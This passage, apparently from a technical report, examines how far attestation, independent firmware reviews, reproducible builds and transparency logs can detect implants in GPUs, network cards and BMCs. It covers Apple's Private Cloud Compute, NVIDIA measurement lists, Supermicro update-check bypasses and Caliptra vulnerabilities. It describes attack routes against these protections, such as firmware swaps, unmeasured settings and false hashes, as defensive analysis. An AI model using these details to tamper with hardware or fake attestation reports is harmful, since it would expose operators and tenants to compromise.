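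The reviewers are approved security firms independent of both vendors and cloud operators. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), written by three employees of one such firm, NCC Group, describes the procedure. The vendor gives the reviewers design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The reviewers first decide which attacks matter for the device, then work through up to three scopes, each building on the one before.

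| Scope | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| 1 | Vulnerabilities that could compromise one component, including a review of firmware source code |
| 2 | Interactions between components, and whether each part trusts the others for good reason |
| 3 | Resistance to physical attack, often with hands-on tests |

These reviews find real problems. In one device, the NCC Group team found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected area, so an attacker could use one to exploit the other. In another, the team disturbed a chip's operation to try to bypass its secure boot and quickly showed that the attack was plausible.

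The vendor then fixes what it can, the reviewers retest, and the vendor may request a public short report. The reviewer signs this report, which names the product and firmware version, gives a hash of the reviewed image and lists any open issues. The hash connects the review to attestation by letting a verifier check whether a device is running an image that an outsider has examined, not just one the vendor approved. Bryankel described plans for Intel to demonstrate this link at the Open Compute Project's 2023 summit.

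Matching the two hashes can take some work, because a short report may give the hash of a whole update file, while the device measures parts of the unpacked file.

A simpler way for a vendor to deceive the reviewers would be to show them clean source code and ship firmware built from different code. This could work if the reviewers get the compiled image from the vendor, because the hash is computed from that image and not from the source code they read. Kondziela and colleagues do not describe a step in which the reviewers compile the firmware themselves.

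A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail because the framework sets out how to review firmware, not which properties a device must have. The buyer has to read the open issues and decide. The vendor also controls publication, so the lack of a short report could mean a bad result or no review. But a vendor must publish the report to claim the S.A.F.E. endorsement, and the reviewer may refuse to issue one if the vendor withheld too much information.

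Reviewers look mainly for mistakes. They might also find a backdoor disguised as a mistake, but its author can prepare for their methods. Later reviews focus on changes since the last one, so an implant that the first review misses may face less scrutiny afterwards.

Bryankel writes that S.A.F.E. and attestation together remove the need to trust a single entity. That is fair if the reviewers built the image or otherwise confirmed its origin, and if the hardware reports the hash truthfully. Otherwise, the operator still relies on the vendor. Early use was also limited. In 2023 AMD was experimenting with a short report for its MI300X GPUs, and SK hynix had published one for a solid-state drive.

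The Open Compute Project added a list of requirements in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices) version 1.0. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes a review service from the company Keysight, lists several:

- a root of trust must measure the firmware and report it through SPDM 1.5 or later;
- a device must prevent a return to old firmware;
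- production firmware must have signatures that withstand quantum computers;
- a server platform must have a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra.

If a device misses a requirement, the S.A.F.E. reviewer records whether it is still secure. The SPDM requirement is hard for existing hardware to meet, since NVIDIA lists SPDM 1.1 for its network cards up to the ConnectX-9.

S.O.L.I.D. makes devices easier to compare, and a buyer can write it into a contract. But a vendor could meet all of these requirements and still sign firmware containing an implant, and Caliptra would measure that firmware accurately.

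### Source code that others can rebuild

If a vendor publishes its source code, anyone can look for an implant in it. But devices run compiled code, and the vendor may have compiled something different from what it published. A reproducible build lets anyone check whether the two match. The vendor publishes the source, the exact tool versions and the build instructions, so that anyone who follows them gets the same image, bit for bit.

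The reference value then no longer has to come from the vendor. Suppose the published source compiles to an image with the hash 15, but the vendor's manifest lists 64. Anyone who rebuilds the firmware will get 15 and can see that the manifest doesn't match the source. If the manifest also lists 15, an operator can trace the hash in a GPU's report back to source code that outsiders have read.

This requires the vendor to control its build process carefully. Compilers may insert the build time or process files in a different order on another machine, and either changes the hash. Outsiders also don't have the vendor's private key, so they must compare the code without the signature.

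Thompson's compiler is a further difficulty, since everyone who rebuilds the firmware with the same tampered compiler gets the same tampered image. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a check that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The tester builds the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then builds the same source again with the result. If the final output is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect matches its source, unless both compilers were tampered with in the same way.

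Vendors of GPUs and network cards have commercial reasons to keep their firmware secret, and some of it may contain code licensed from others. As a compromise, they could let a S.A.F.E. reviewer compile the firmware privately and sign the hash. The public would have to trust the reviewer, but the vendor would no longer be the only source of the hash.

### Public logs of firmware hashes

A vendor under pressure from a government might put an implant in firmware for one customer only. That is safer for the vendor than infecting everyone, because few people would see the image. An ordinary signature lets the customer check that the vendor approved the image, but not that other customers received the same one.

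NVIDIA states in the privacy notice for its online GPU reference value service that it collects IP addresses and the unique identity of a customer's GPU. The service could in principle use this information to send one customer a different manifest from the one other customers get, though there is no sign that NVIDIA treats customers differently.

A transparency log is a public, append-only list designed to expose this. The vendor enters the hash of every release, and the verifier accepts only firmware that is in the log. Such logs typically combine their entries into a tree of hashes. With four releases whose hashes are a, b, c and d, a simplified tree is:

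root = hash(hash(a ‖ b) ‖ hash(c ‖ d))

To prove that c is in the log, the log's operator supplies d and hash(a ‖ b). The verifier computes the rest and compares the result with the signed root. The proof stays short as the log grows, with only 20 hashes for about a million entries. A similar proof shows that a new root extends an older one, so the operator can't quietly delete or replace an entry.

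| What the vendor does with the special image | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sends it without entering it in the log | The customer's verifier rejects the firmware |
| Enters it in the public log | Everyone sees an extra release and can ask what it is |
| Shows the customer a separate copy of the log | The customer's root differs from everyone else's |
| Puts the implant in the release for all customers | The log looks normal, but anyone with the image can examine it |

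In the second outcome, somebody has to notice the extra entry and get hold of the image, so a log that contains hashes but no images does little to reveal what the firmware does. The third outcome is useful only if customers compare their roots or independent organisations sign the one they have seen. The device still supplies the measurement, so a log can't help if the device reports the hash of a public release while running something else.

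### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has combined most of these measures in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service that runs AI requests too large for a customer's iPhone or Mac. When Apple introduced the service in 2024, it designed the chips, wrote the operating system and ran the servers, so a user who distrusted Apple faced the full circular argument. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the company's response, which was to publish the software its servers run and make users' devices check it.

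Apple puts measurements of all PCC code in a public append-only log. A user's device encrypts each request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log. Apple also publishes the software images within 90 days of logging or once a relevant software update is available, whichever is sooner. The images include unencrypted versions of the startup code and the firmware for the Secure Enclave, the part of the chip that guards keys. A special release for one victim would therefore have to appear in the public log.

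At the factory, Apple takes an inventory and high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams revalidate it by comparing data from independent sources, while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after these checks, and users' devices will not send data to a server without one.

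Imaging is good evidence that a board has no extra component or substituted part, provided the staff have a sound reference to compare the pictures with. It is not designed to find a small change within a chip. The outside observer can confirm that Apple followed its procedure, but an implant that Apple had designed into its own processor's silicon could pass every step.

PCC also makes a few compromised servers less useful for spying on a particular person. An outside company relays the requests and hides users' internet addresses, and each device encrypts its request for only a small set of servers. The system that assigns the servers doesn't know who the user is, so it can't steer a chosen person to a tampered machine. An implant in every server would defeat this protection, but researchers would have far more chances to find it.

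Independent auditors examine how Apple prepares and verifies the servers. Apple publishes their reports quarterly, and each report covers twelve months. The auditors express no opinion on the AI services.

Outside researchers have also found flaws in PCC. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one that allowed access to files outside their intended folder. Apple paid one researcher $150,000 for finding it. The discovery supports Apple's decision to open the system to inspection. It also shows the limit of a log, because software with an undiscovered flaw still matches its logged hash.

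### Two vendors and a hardware ledger

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to machines it had not built. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers are in Google's cloud and combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan chip. Apple added two safeguards against supply-chain attacks. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation also relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

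The ledger should help most with counterfeit or substituted devices, since a GPU with an unlisted identity would stand out. Its value depends on how Apple or Google inspected the hardware before adding it to the ledger. In 2024, Apple described component imaging and an outside observer for its own servers, but it didn't mention either for the machines at Google in its 2026 announcement. A genuine GPU with a factory implant would also have a valid identity, so it could still enter the ledger.

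InfoQ (2026) takes the two-vendor rule to mean that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break the chain of verification. That is an improvement if the two roots independently measure the same firmware, because a false hash from one vendor's root would then contradict the other's report.

Two roots of trust that work correctly would still accept an implant signed by the vendor. If NVIDIA released GPU firmware with a backdoor, both roots could report its hash correctly, and the hash would match NVIDIA's reference value. The second root confirms which firmware is running, but someone still has to examine that firmware for backdoors.

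The second root must also be able to inspect the component. Titan sits next to a server's boot flash, and Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture* pairs it with Caliptra blocks that take measurements from inside chips. Neither lets Google inspect an NVIDIA GPU's circuits. Apple's announcement doesn't specify which two roots cover the GPU, or whether the second measures the GPU's firmware or only the software around it. The rule therefore offers little protection against a silicon implant in the GPU itself, although the implant might depend on another company's part to send data out of the server.

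Outsiders can inspect more of the software than in an ordinary cloud. Apple and Google built an open-source host stack, the software beneath the virtual machines, specifically for PCC, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Apple also promised to publish all binaries for the Google machines. It says its transparency rules cover firmware, but it doesn't state whether outsiders will get NVIDIA's GPU firmware in a readable form.

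At the Confidential Computing Summit that month, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented four levels of security for cloud AI. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that only the highest level includes defences against compromised hardware in the supply chain. Apple had warned in its announcement that the machines at Google would receive the full set of protections gradually over the summer. The audit for the year to April 2026 predates the expansion, so it provides no evidence about those machines.

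Critics object that Apple does not offer reproducible builds. *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source produces the code on the servers. It compares this with a similar gap that the security company Trail of Bits reported in WhatsApp's private AI system.

The criticism is right about source code, but it doesn't undermine the log. Researchers can check the published binaries against the log, and users' devices check the servers against it, so outsiders can examine the code that runs. Apple has published source for only some parts of that code, including the component that checks a server's attestation, as SecurityWeek reported. For the rest, researchers must work backwards from compiled code, which is slower and makes a hidden implant more likely to escape notice.

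### Can a buyer check a chip against its published design?

Caliptra's supporters can answer the sceptics that a published design leaves a vendor fewer places to hide an implant, though only in the root of trust, not the rest of the chip. Outsiders have also reviewed Caliptra, and the section "Whether a compromised device can still give a clean report" covers the results. A published design helps a buyer only to the extent that they can confirm the chip in the server matches it.

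A buyer can get fairly close to verifying Caliptra's updatable firmware by compiling the published source and comparing its hash with the one in the chip's certificates. This works if the build is reproducible and the chipmaker has used the code unmodified, as intended in the Caliptra specification. But the chip supplies the hash, so the comparison is reliable only if the circuits and the ROM are genuine.

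Circuits are much harder to check. The project publishes their design in a hardware description language. The chipmaker's tools turn this into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. The foundry makes the chip from the layout. Someone could add an implant at any of these stages, and the buyer receives only a sealed package.

Testing the finished chip from outside is unlikely to reveal a well-hidden implant. If an implant activates only when it receives one particular 64-bit value, trying all 2⁶⁴ values at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. The buyer also doesn't know which input to test or what the implant does once activated.

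A laboratory can instead open a chip, remove its layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. This is difficult for a modern GPU, which has billions of tiny transistors. The laboratory also needs the layout, which is normally secret. Caliptra's published design doesn't include the layout, because each chipmaker produces its own.

The examination destroys the chip, so a buyer can only test samples. If a fraction p of the GPUs contain an implant and the laboratory examines n of them at random, the chance of missing every bad one is:

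(1 − p)ⁿ

If every GPU has the implant, the first sample contains it, though the laboratory still has to recognise it. If only one GPU in a hundred does, the buyer must destroy about 300 for a 95% chance of including one with the implant. Few buyers could afford that at the price of AI hardware, and an attacker who targeted a handful of machines would probably escape detection anyway.

A large buyer could demand that the chipmaker give an independent laboratory the chip's layout and let the laboratory choose chips from ordinary deliveries. The layout is one of the chipmaker's most valuable secrets. Comparing the chips with it would not reveal an implant that the vendor had designed in from the start, so the laboratory would also need to examine the layout itself.

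## How much of a GPU, network card or BMC is measured

An attestation report can have a valid signature and match every reference value even if the device has an implant in unmeasured code. The case for each kind of root of trust therefore depends on how much of a real device it measures.

SPDM lets vendors choose what a device measures. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023) is stricter and requires a device to measure everything that affects its security, including code, security state and configuration. The device must also leave out data that changes often or doesn't affect security, because otherwise a healthy device would keep failing its checks. Vendors still decide which data meets these criteria, and their products differ a great deal in what they measure.

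### NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network card

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* lists every block in the card's SPDM report and marks the ones that have a value in the published reference file. In version 1.3.0 of the list, 20 blocks contain information:

| Block | What the card reports | In the reference file? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version of this list of blocks | Yes |
| 2 | Hash of the security controller's firmware | Yes |
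| 3–6 | Hashes of four sets of firmware settings, two from the server maker and two from NVIDIA | Yes |
| 7, 8 | Firmware version numbers | Yes |
| 9, 10 | Firmware security versions | Yes |
| 11 | Hash of the network controller's firmware | Yes |
| 12 | Hash of the hardware configuration | No |
| 13 | Hash of the hardware configuration specific to this card | No |
| 14 | Status of debug tokens | Yes, with every bit clear |
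| 15, 16 | Firmware hashes that should match those in the card's certificates | Yes |
| 17, 51 | Device identifiers | Yes |
| 18 | Minimum security versions | No |
| 50 | Details for debug tokens, including the card's unique identifier | No |

The measurements cover the firmware well. If someone in a warehouse rewrote the code of the security controller or the network controller, block 2 or block 11 would no longer match NVIDIA's value. Changing only the firmware settings would alter one of blocks 3 to 6.

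The list also has gaps. No block has the SPDM type for permanent boot code, so the report contains no separate hash of the ROM, where a silicon implant could be. Block 11 is a single hash, and NVIDIA doesn't list the programs it covers, so a buyer couldn't tell from the list whether the hash leaves out the firmware of a small processor on the card.

Block 14 records the use of debug tokens, which unlock debugging features on a card. It has two bits for each of three kinds of token. One shows whether the token is in use now, and the other shows whether it has been applied since the last reset. A factory worker could therefore use a token, remove it, reset the card and ship it with every bit clear. Any altered firmware would still change a hash that has a reference value, but altered hardware settings might change only blocks 12 and 13.

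### Hardware settings without a reference value

NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, which covers a switch for its server racks, tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. A verifier that applied this rule to the ConnectX-9 would ignore both hardware-configuration hashes.

An older card gives an idea of what such a hash can contain. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* describes the one hash without a reference value as the chip's security parameters, which are set by fuses and straps (pins whose wiring selects an option). Palmer lists fuses and straps that enable test interfaces among the settings that could compromise a device. A factory worker who wanted to weaken a card without touching its firmware might well change these settings.

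NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* states that the reference file includes only measurements that affect a device's security. That doesn't easily explain why the file omits a block named "security parameters". A more plausible reason is that some of the omitted values differ from card to card, so a file for a whole product line can't list them. NVIDIA does label block 13 of the ConnectX-9 "instance-based". Block 12 has no such label, so NVIDIA could perhaps publish its expected values.

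Even without reference values, a verifier can use the two hashes in several ways:

- It can save both hashes when a card arrives and compare later reports with them. Palmer lists this among the common ways to establish trust, but it has the same blind spot for factory changes as NICo's first measurements.
- It can compare block 12 across cards of the same model. If 399 of 400 cards report one value, the odd one deserves a closer look. A change made to every card would go unnoticed.
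- It can check both hashes against a list of expected values by serial number, if NVIDIA agrees to supply one. The list should arrive separately from the cards, so that someone who intercepts the shipment can't change both.

A hash that differs does not reveal which setting changed, so the operator would still need NVIDIA's help to interpret it.

Block 18 is easier to use because it contains plain numbers, so a verifier can set its own limit without a reference value from NVIDIA. For example, if a card runs firmware with security version 7 but has a minimum of 4, the current firmware may be sound, but the card would still accept signed firmware with security version 4, 5 or 6.

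### How coverage varies between cards and firmware versions

The BlueField-3, the network card with its own operating system, has more values that an operator can't interpret. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists three firmware hashes, for the security controller, the network controller and the card's Arm processor, all with reference values. Six more hashes cover the individual card's rollback counters and security configuration and have no reference values. The card hashes its rollback counters instead of reporting the numbers, so a verifier can't check them against a minimum as it can on the ConnectX-9.

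According to NVIDIA, one of the BlueField-3's certificates also contains a hash of the hardware configuration together with the first updatable firmware. An operator who keeps a copy of the certificate can therefore notice a later change in either. The list of measurements has no separate entry for the card's operating system, so the report may not cover it.

Updates can also change what a card measures and how the measurements are numbered. On the ConnectX-7, NVIDIA lists debug-token status only for future firmware releases, so reports from earlier firmware don't include it. Block 7 contains the device identifier in version 1.1.0 of that card's measurement list and the debug-token status in version 1.2.0. A verifier has to read the version first, or it may compare a value with the wrong reference.

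NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* lists these network cards as supporting challenges and signed measurements, but not the fresh measurements that Palmer requires. An operator may therefore have to reset a card to get current values.

### NVIDIA's GPUs

A GPU's firmware comes from two places. Flash memory on the GPU board holds the VBIOS, which contains the firmware the GPU needs to start. The rest comes with the driver, the host software that controls the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* traces how this second part loads on an H100, an older NVIDIA GPU:

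1. The driver puts two firmware images in ordinary host memory.
2. A security processor in the GPU copies the first image and verifies NVIDIA's signature on it.
3. The first image starts. It copies the second, larger image into the GPU's memory and verifies that too.
4. The second image starts on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU.

The verifier needs one reference file for the VBIOS version and another for the driver version because the firmware has two sources. It reads both version numbers from the GPU's report and downloads the matching files. The results listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include a check that the two files do not both define a measurement with the same number. Other results show whether secure boot and debugging are on.

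NVIDIA's "driver measurements" cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, according to a reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* One developer loaded a modified driver on the host, and the GPU's report still passed. In confidential computing, a tenant has to check the driver through the attestation of the virtual machine. A tenant who checks only the GPU could expose data to a hostile driver before it reaches the GPU.

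The report's signature depends on a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|
| Root | Its own copy |
| Model | The driver |
| Provisioner | The driver |
| Device identity | The GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could present a complete certificate chain ending at an attacker's root.

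At the factory, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into the GPU's fuses. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive the attestation key, which signs the report. As in Caliptra, changing that firmware changes the attestation key. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. NVIDIA's verifier also checks that the firmware hash in this certificate matches the report.

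*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the report's 64 records as hashes of components such as firmware or configuration, but its account of attestation doesn't identify which component each record covers. According to the forum reply, the measurements include the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware the driver loads. Without a public list like the one for the ConnectX-9, a buyer can't check whether the 64 records cover all the code in the GPU.

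The researchers had to work mostly from outside, because NVIDIA keeps the GPU's firmware closed. They intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents and talks. Several things remained unclear:

- NVIDIA's sources disagree about which processor in the GPU performs attestation. A conference talk assigns the job to the Foundation Security Processor, while the patents assign it to another processor, SEC2.
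- The GSP apparently starts SEC2, but the researchers could not observe the handover inside the chip.
- In confidential-computing mode, 1,042 of about 4.2 million register locations still returned non-zero values to the host. The researchers found no public documentation that explains what each register does.

The study concludes that which processor performs attestation makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted part of the GPU. That is reasonable if the attacker is outside the GPU. But a buyer who suspects an implant in the firmware needs to know which processor takes the measurements, and what measures that processor's firmware first.

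The tests covered one H100 at a time. The driver's code suggests that on Blackwell, the next generation, SEC2 can also start the GSP, so the results may not fully apply to newer GPUs such as those in a B300 server.

### AMD's MA35D and unsigned reports

A device can measure nearly all its firmware and still give a verifier little evidence. AMD's Alveo MA35D accelerator card can report hashes of ten firmware images. *SPDM Attestation*, from AMD's Xilinx business, lists two images for the card's management controller and four for each of its two main chips. These include backup copies as well as active ones, which is useful because an attacker could hide an implant in a backup copy and later cause the card to start from it.

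But the card does not support signatures or challenges, and it has no command for fetching a certificate. A BMC requests each measurement separately, and the management controller returns the value with no proof of where it came from. In the earlier worked example, a verifier with no signature to check would have accepted the edited value of 15.

An attacker could also fake the answers without editing messages on the bus. A hostile BMC could make them up without contacting the card, and a counterfeit card could return values copied from a genuine one.

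The signature on the card's reference file protects only the expected hashes, so a verifier can't tell from it what the card is running.

Unsigned measurements are still useful for catching honest mistakes. If a technician forgets to update a card, the report will probably show the old version. An operator with other reasons to trust the BMC and the bus could give the values more weight, but could not use them to detect tampering by someone who controls either. The documentation dates from 2023, so operators should check whether later firmware adds signatures.

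Partial or missing SPDM support in devices also affects server makers' default settings. HPE's BMC, iLO, can use SPDM to authenticate PCIe cards and some solid-state drives. According to HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)*, the setting is off by default because not all components are expected to support the protocol. While it is off, iLO may never request a report from a card that could sign a complete one.

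### Supermicro's BMCs

Between January 2025 and January 2026, Supermicro, a large server maker, had to fix the check on its BMC updates three times.

Before installing an update, a Supermicro BMC verifies a signature over certain parts of the firmware image. The BMC read the list of parts to check from a table inside the image. An attacker could rearrange the image and change the table, without breaking the cryptography, so that the signature still matched but the BMC would install altered code.

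| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Supermicro published patches for three flaws that NVIDIA's security researchers had found, including one in this check |
| September 2025 | The security company Binarly disclosed a way around the fix and a similar flaw in other products |
| October 2025 | Binarly told Supermicro that it had also got around the fix for the second flaw |
| January 2026 | Supermicro released new patches for both versions of the check |

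Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* gives the last flaw on the X13SEM-F motherboard a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. To exploit the flaws, an attacker needed administrator access to the BMC or had to trick an administrator into installing the image. A company that assembles or configures servers before delivery may well have that access.

Supermicro advertises a root of trust for its BMC firmware, which should have protected the X13SEM-F even when the update check failed. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how Binarly tested this. The researchers changed a small part of the BMC's kernel, the core of its operating system, and got the modified image past the flawed update check. They used the board's debugging pins to watch it start. The altered kernel ran because the board checked only the bootloader, the program that loads the kernel, at startup.

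The test found two separate failures of signature checking. The update check accepted an altered image, and secure boot stopped too early to catch it. It did not test attestation, so it is not evidence that a BMC signed a false report. Whether a report would have exposed the altered kernel depends on what the report measures:

| Does secure boot check the kernel? | Does the report measure the kernel? | What happens to an altered kernel |
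|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The BMC refuses to run it |
| Yes | No | The BMC refuses to run it |
| No | Yes | It runs, but its hash does not match |
| No | No | It runs, and every reported value can still match |

Binarly's result puts the X13SEM-F in one of the last two rows. If a vendor measures only the code that secure boot checks, a single gap defeats both secure boot and measurement.

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes a different method for the BMC on the GB200 switch tray. A separate chip measures the firmware image in each of the BMC's two flash chips, as well as the separate chip's own firmware, and signs the result. If an attacker altered a kernel in either flash chip, the hash should change even if the BMC's own secure boot failed to check that kernel. This assumes that the measured image includes the kernel and that the BMC runs the same code the separate chip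 read.

Supermicro's January 2026 patches fixed the update check. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reviewed the new code for two boards and found that it blocked the known attacks and the installation of older, vulnerable images. But Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, so the old images still had valid signatures and only the other checks kept them out. On the X13SEM-F, the earlier checks ran in a protected environment, but the new ones ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already had full control of that system could potentially bypass them.

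The review covers updates and does not describe a change to the boot check. If the X13SEM-F still checks only the bootloader at startup, the patches would not stop someone with a flash programmer from changing the kernel while the server is in transit.

### What an operator should ask a vendor to measure and sign

Asking whether a device "supports attestation" is not enough, since the ConnectX-9 and the MA35D both report measurements over SPDM. Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, the text of the Open Compute Project's S.O.L.I.D. rules, gives buyers a better starting point. Together with the products above, it suggests several requests:

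- **A map of the firmware.** The vendor should list every processor on the device and every stored firmware image, including backups, with the measurement block that covers each. Palmer already requires a statement of how a device meets the Open Compute Project's rules, and the map could be part of it.
- **Settings as well as code.** Hummel requires measurements of configuration and of whether debug or recovery modes are on. The vendor should also supply the expected values, with a separate signed list for settings that differ between devices.
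- **A signature over every measurement.** The device should accept a nonce from the operator's own verifier. On the GB200 switch tray, the BMC chooses the nonce if the person requesting a report through one of NVIDIA's interfaces leaves it out.
- **New measurements whenever firmware reloads.** Hummel warns that malicious code loaded after a partial reset might otherwise go undetected.
- **A debug record that survives a reset.** SPDM's device-mode block can provide one, but the ConnectX-9's list has no block of that type.
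- **Minimum security versions as plain numbers.** An operator can then see which old releases a device would still accept.
- **The last piece of code that secure boot verifies.** For a BMC, the answer should include the kernel and the programs that run on it.

An operator can test some of the answers on a spare device by installing a different signed release of one piece of firmware, restarting the device and comparing the new report with the old one. The hash that is supposed to cover that firmware should change. If only the version number changes, the operator should ask the vendor what the hash covers before buying more devices.

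## Whether a compromised device can still give a clean report

A report that covers all of a device's firmware is useful only if its measurements are accurate. In a GPU with Caliptra, the chipmaker's code supplies some of the hashes that Caliptra signs. If an attacker controls that code, the chip may produce a validly signed report in which every value matches the expected one.

### Where the hashes come from

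In passive mode, the chip's other code sends Caliptra every hash except the one for Caliptra's own firmware. In subsystem mode, Caliptra still accepts hashes of anything the manufacturer control unit (MCU) loaded before Caliptra's firmware started.

The specification's threat table lists no mitigation for false hashes from the chip's own code. In May 2026, CHIPS Alliance also listed no mitigation for an attacker who changes a true hash on its way to Caliptra.

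Caliptra is specified to protect its most valuable secrets even from an attacker who controls all the chip's updatable code, including Caliptra's own. Its hardware keeps the unique device secret where software can't read it, so hostile GPU firmware shouldn't be able to copy the secret and sign reports elsewhere. But the firmware can still send Caliptra a false hash to sign.

As with a TPM, altered code can send false hashes for whatever it loads next, but it can't remove its own hash if an honest earlier stage has recorded it. The result depends on how the hostile code got in:

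| How the hostile code got in | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Someone altered an image, and honest code measured it before running it | The altered image's hash, which doesn't match |
| The vendor included it in a signed release | The release's true hash, which matches |
| It is in ROM that runs before any measurement | Whatever that ROM sends |
| Someone took over genuine firmware while it was running | The genuine firmware's hash, which matches |
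| Someone changed the image after the check but before it ran | The genuine image's hash, which matches |

Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) audited Caliptra for NCC Group in *Caliptra Security Assessment*. In the version they examined, another part of the chip loaded Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra could not verify what that part was running. They concluded that this other part was the real root of trust for measurement, and recommended letting Caliptra load its own firmware from flash.

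Subsystem mode partly solves this problem because Caliptra's ROM loads its own firmware from the interface to the board. But the MCU's ROM starts at the same time and may load code or settings first, so the verifier still has to trust the MCU's ROM to hash them correctly.

### Firmware that an attacker takes over while it runs

A measurement taken at startup covers the code as it was loaded. If an attacker later uses a firmware bug to run other instructions in memory, the stored image doesn't change. The reported hash is still correct for that image, but it no longer shows what the device is doing.

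NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team reports 18 vulnerabilities in data-centre BMC firmware and nine working exploits in *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. If an attacker used a bug to change only the contents of a BMC's memory, the BMC could pass attestation with the same hash before and after the attack.

Hashing the code again while it runs would catch an attacker who had overwritten it, but not one who had changed only the data that determines which instructions run next. Kisliakov and colleagues considered this second method the most likely way to run an attacker's program on Caliptra itself. Caliptra locks the memory that holds its code, so an attacker would probably have to string together fragments of the genuine code in an order its programmers never intended, which would leave the code's hash unchanged.

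Caliptra has a partial defence called control-flow integrity, which halts the processor if certain functions don't run as expected. In the version NCC Group audited, only the ROM used it, and coverage there was incomplete.

A full restart clears hostile code that exists only in memory, so an operator can restart a GPU between tenants and request a new report before loading anything sensitive. The restart doesn't fix the bug, so the attacker may be able to get back in. To keep the attacker out, the operator has to install a corrected version and reject the old one, which is possible only after someone has found the bug.

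Attestation currently covers a BMC's image as a whole. CHIPS Alliance listed a talk for October 2026 in which Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense would propose measuring each software package separately. With a hash for each package, an operator could quickly find every BMC that contains a vulnerable package. The hashes would still describe the packages at startup, so they wouldn't show whether anyone had exploited the vulnerability since.

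### A flaw in Caliptra's ROM that made its reports false

In August 2026, the Caliptra project disclosed a flaw in its ROM, CVE-2026-11835, that could make the chip report the wrong hash for Caliptra's own firmware. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an attacker could modify firmware after the ROM had verified it and before the ROM loaded it. Attestation would still report the hash of the verified version.

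An interposer between Cerberus and a BMC produces the same outcome, but here the swap could happen inside the chip, without added hardware.

DICE doesn't help if the chip derives its keys from the recorded hash. In the earlier DICE example, the genuine runtime firmware hashes to 37 and receives the secret 84. If an altered version hashes to 50 and the ROM records 50, the altered version receives the secret 97 and can't sign with the genuine version's key. But if the record still contains 37, the altered version receives 84, and its signatures pass.

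The rest of the report could then be wrong too, because the verifier relies on Caliptra's runtime firmware for measurements of the chip's other code.

An attacker could exploit the flaw only under several conditions:

- The chip has ROM version 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 and runs in subsystem mode.
- The attacker already controls the MCU's firmware.
- The MCU can write to unprotected memory that Caliptra can also reach.

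The last condition depends on how the chipmaker connected and protected the memory, so the same ROM flaw may be exploitable in one chip but not in another.

The Caliptra project gave the flaw a severity score of 5.6 out of 10 (medium). NIST had not published its own score. The project assumed serious harm to the integrity of Caliptra itself but no harm to any other system. That is reasonable for ranking bugs within a chip, but it leaves out the harm that follows when a remote verifier accepts a false report and sends the GPU a tenant's keys or a model. An operator who relies on attestation to decide when to release keys or models should treat the flaw as more serious than its score suggests.

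### Other flaws that the project disclosed in 2026

CVE-2026-5818 let an attacker bypass Caliptra's check of new MCU firmware during live updates, which replace firmware without a full restart. The bypass was possible because Caliptra's runtime firmware mishandled the result of an internal step. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026), a copy of the official record, lists runtime versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0 as affected and versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as fixed. It credits NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team with finding the flaw. The record doesn't specify which hash the chip would report for the unverified firmware, so it isn't evidence of a false report.

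CVE-2026-5818 could make the ROM flaw, CVE-2026-11835, easier to exploit. Exploiting the ROM flaw requires hostile MCU firmware, and CVE-2026-5818 weakens the check that should keep such firmware out. A chip with both flaws is at more risk than either score alone indicates.

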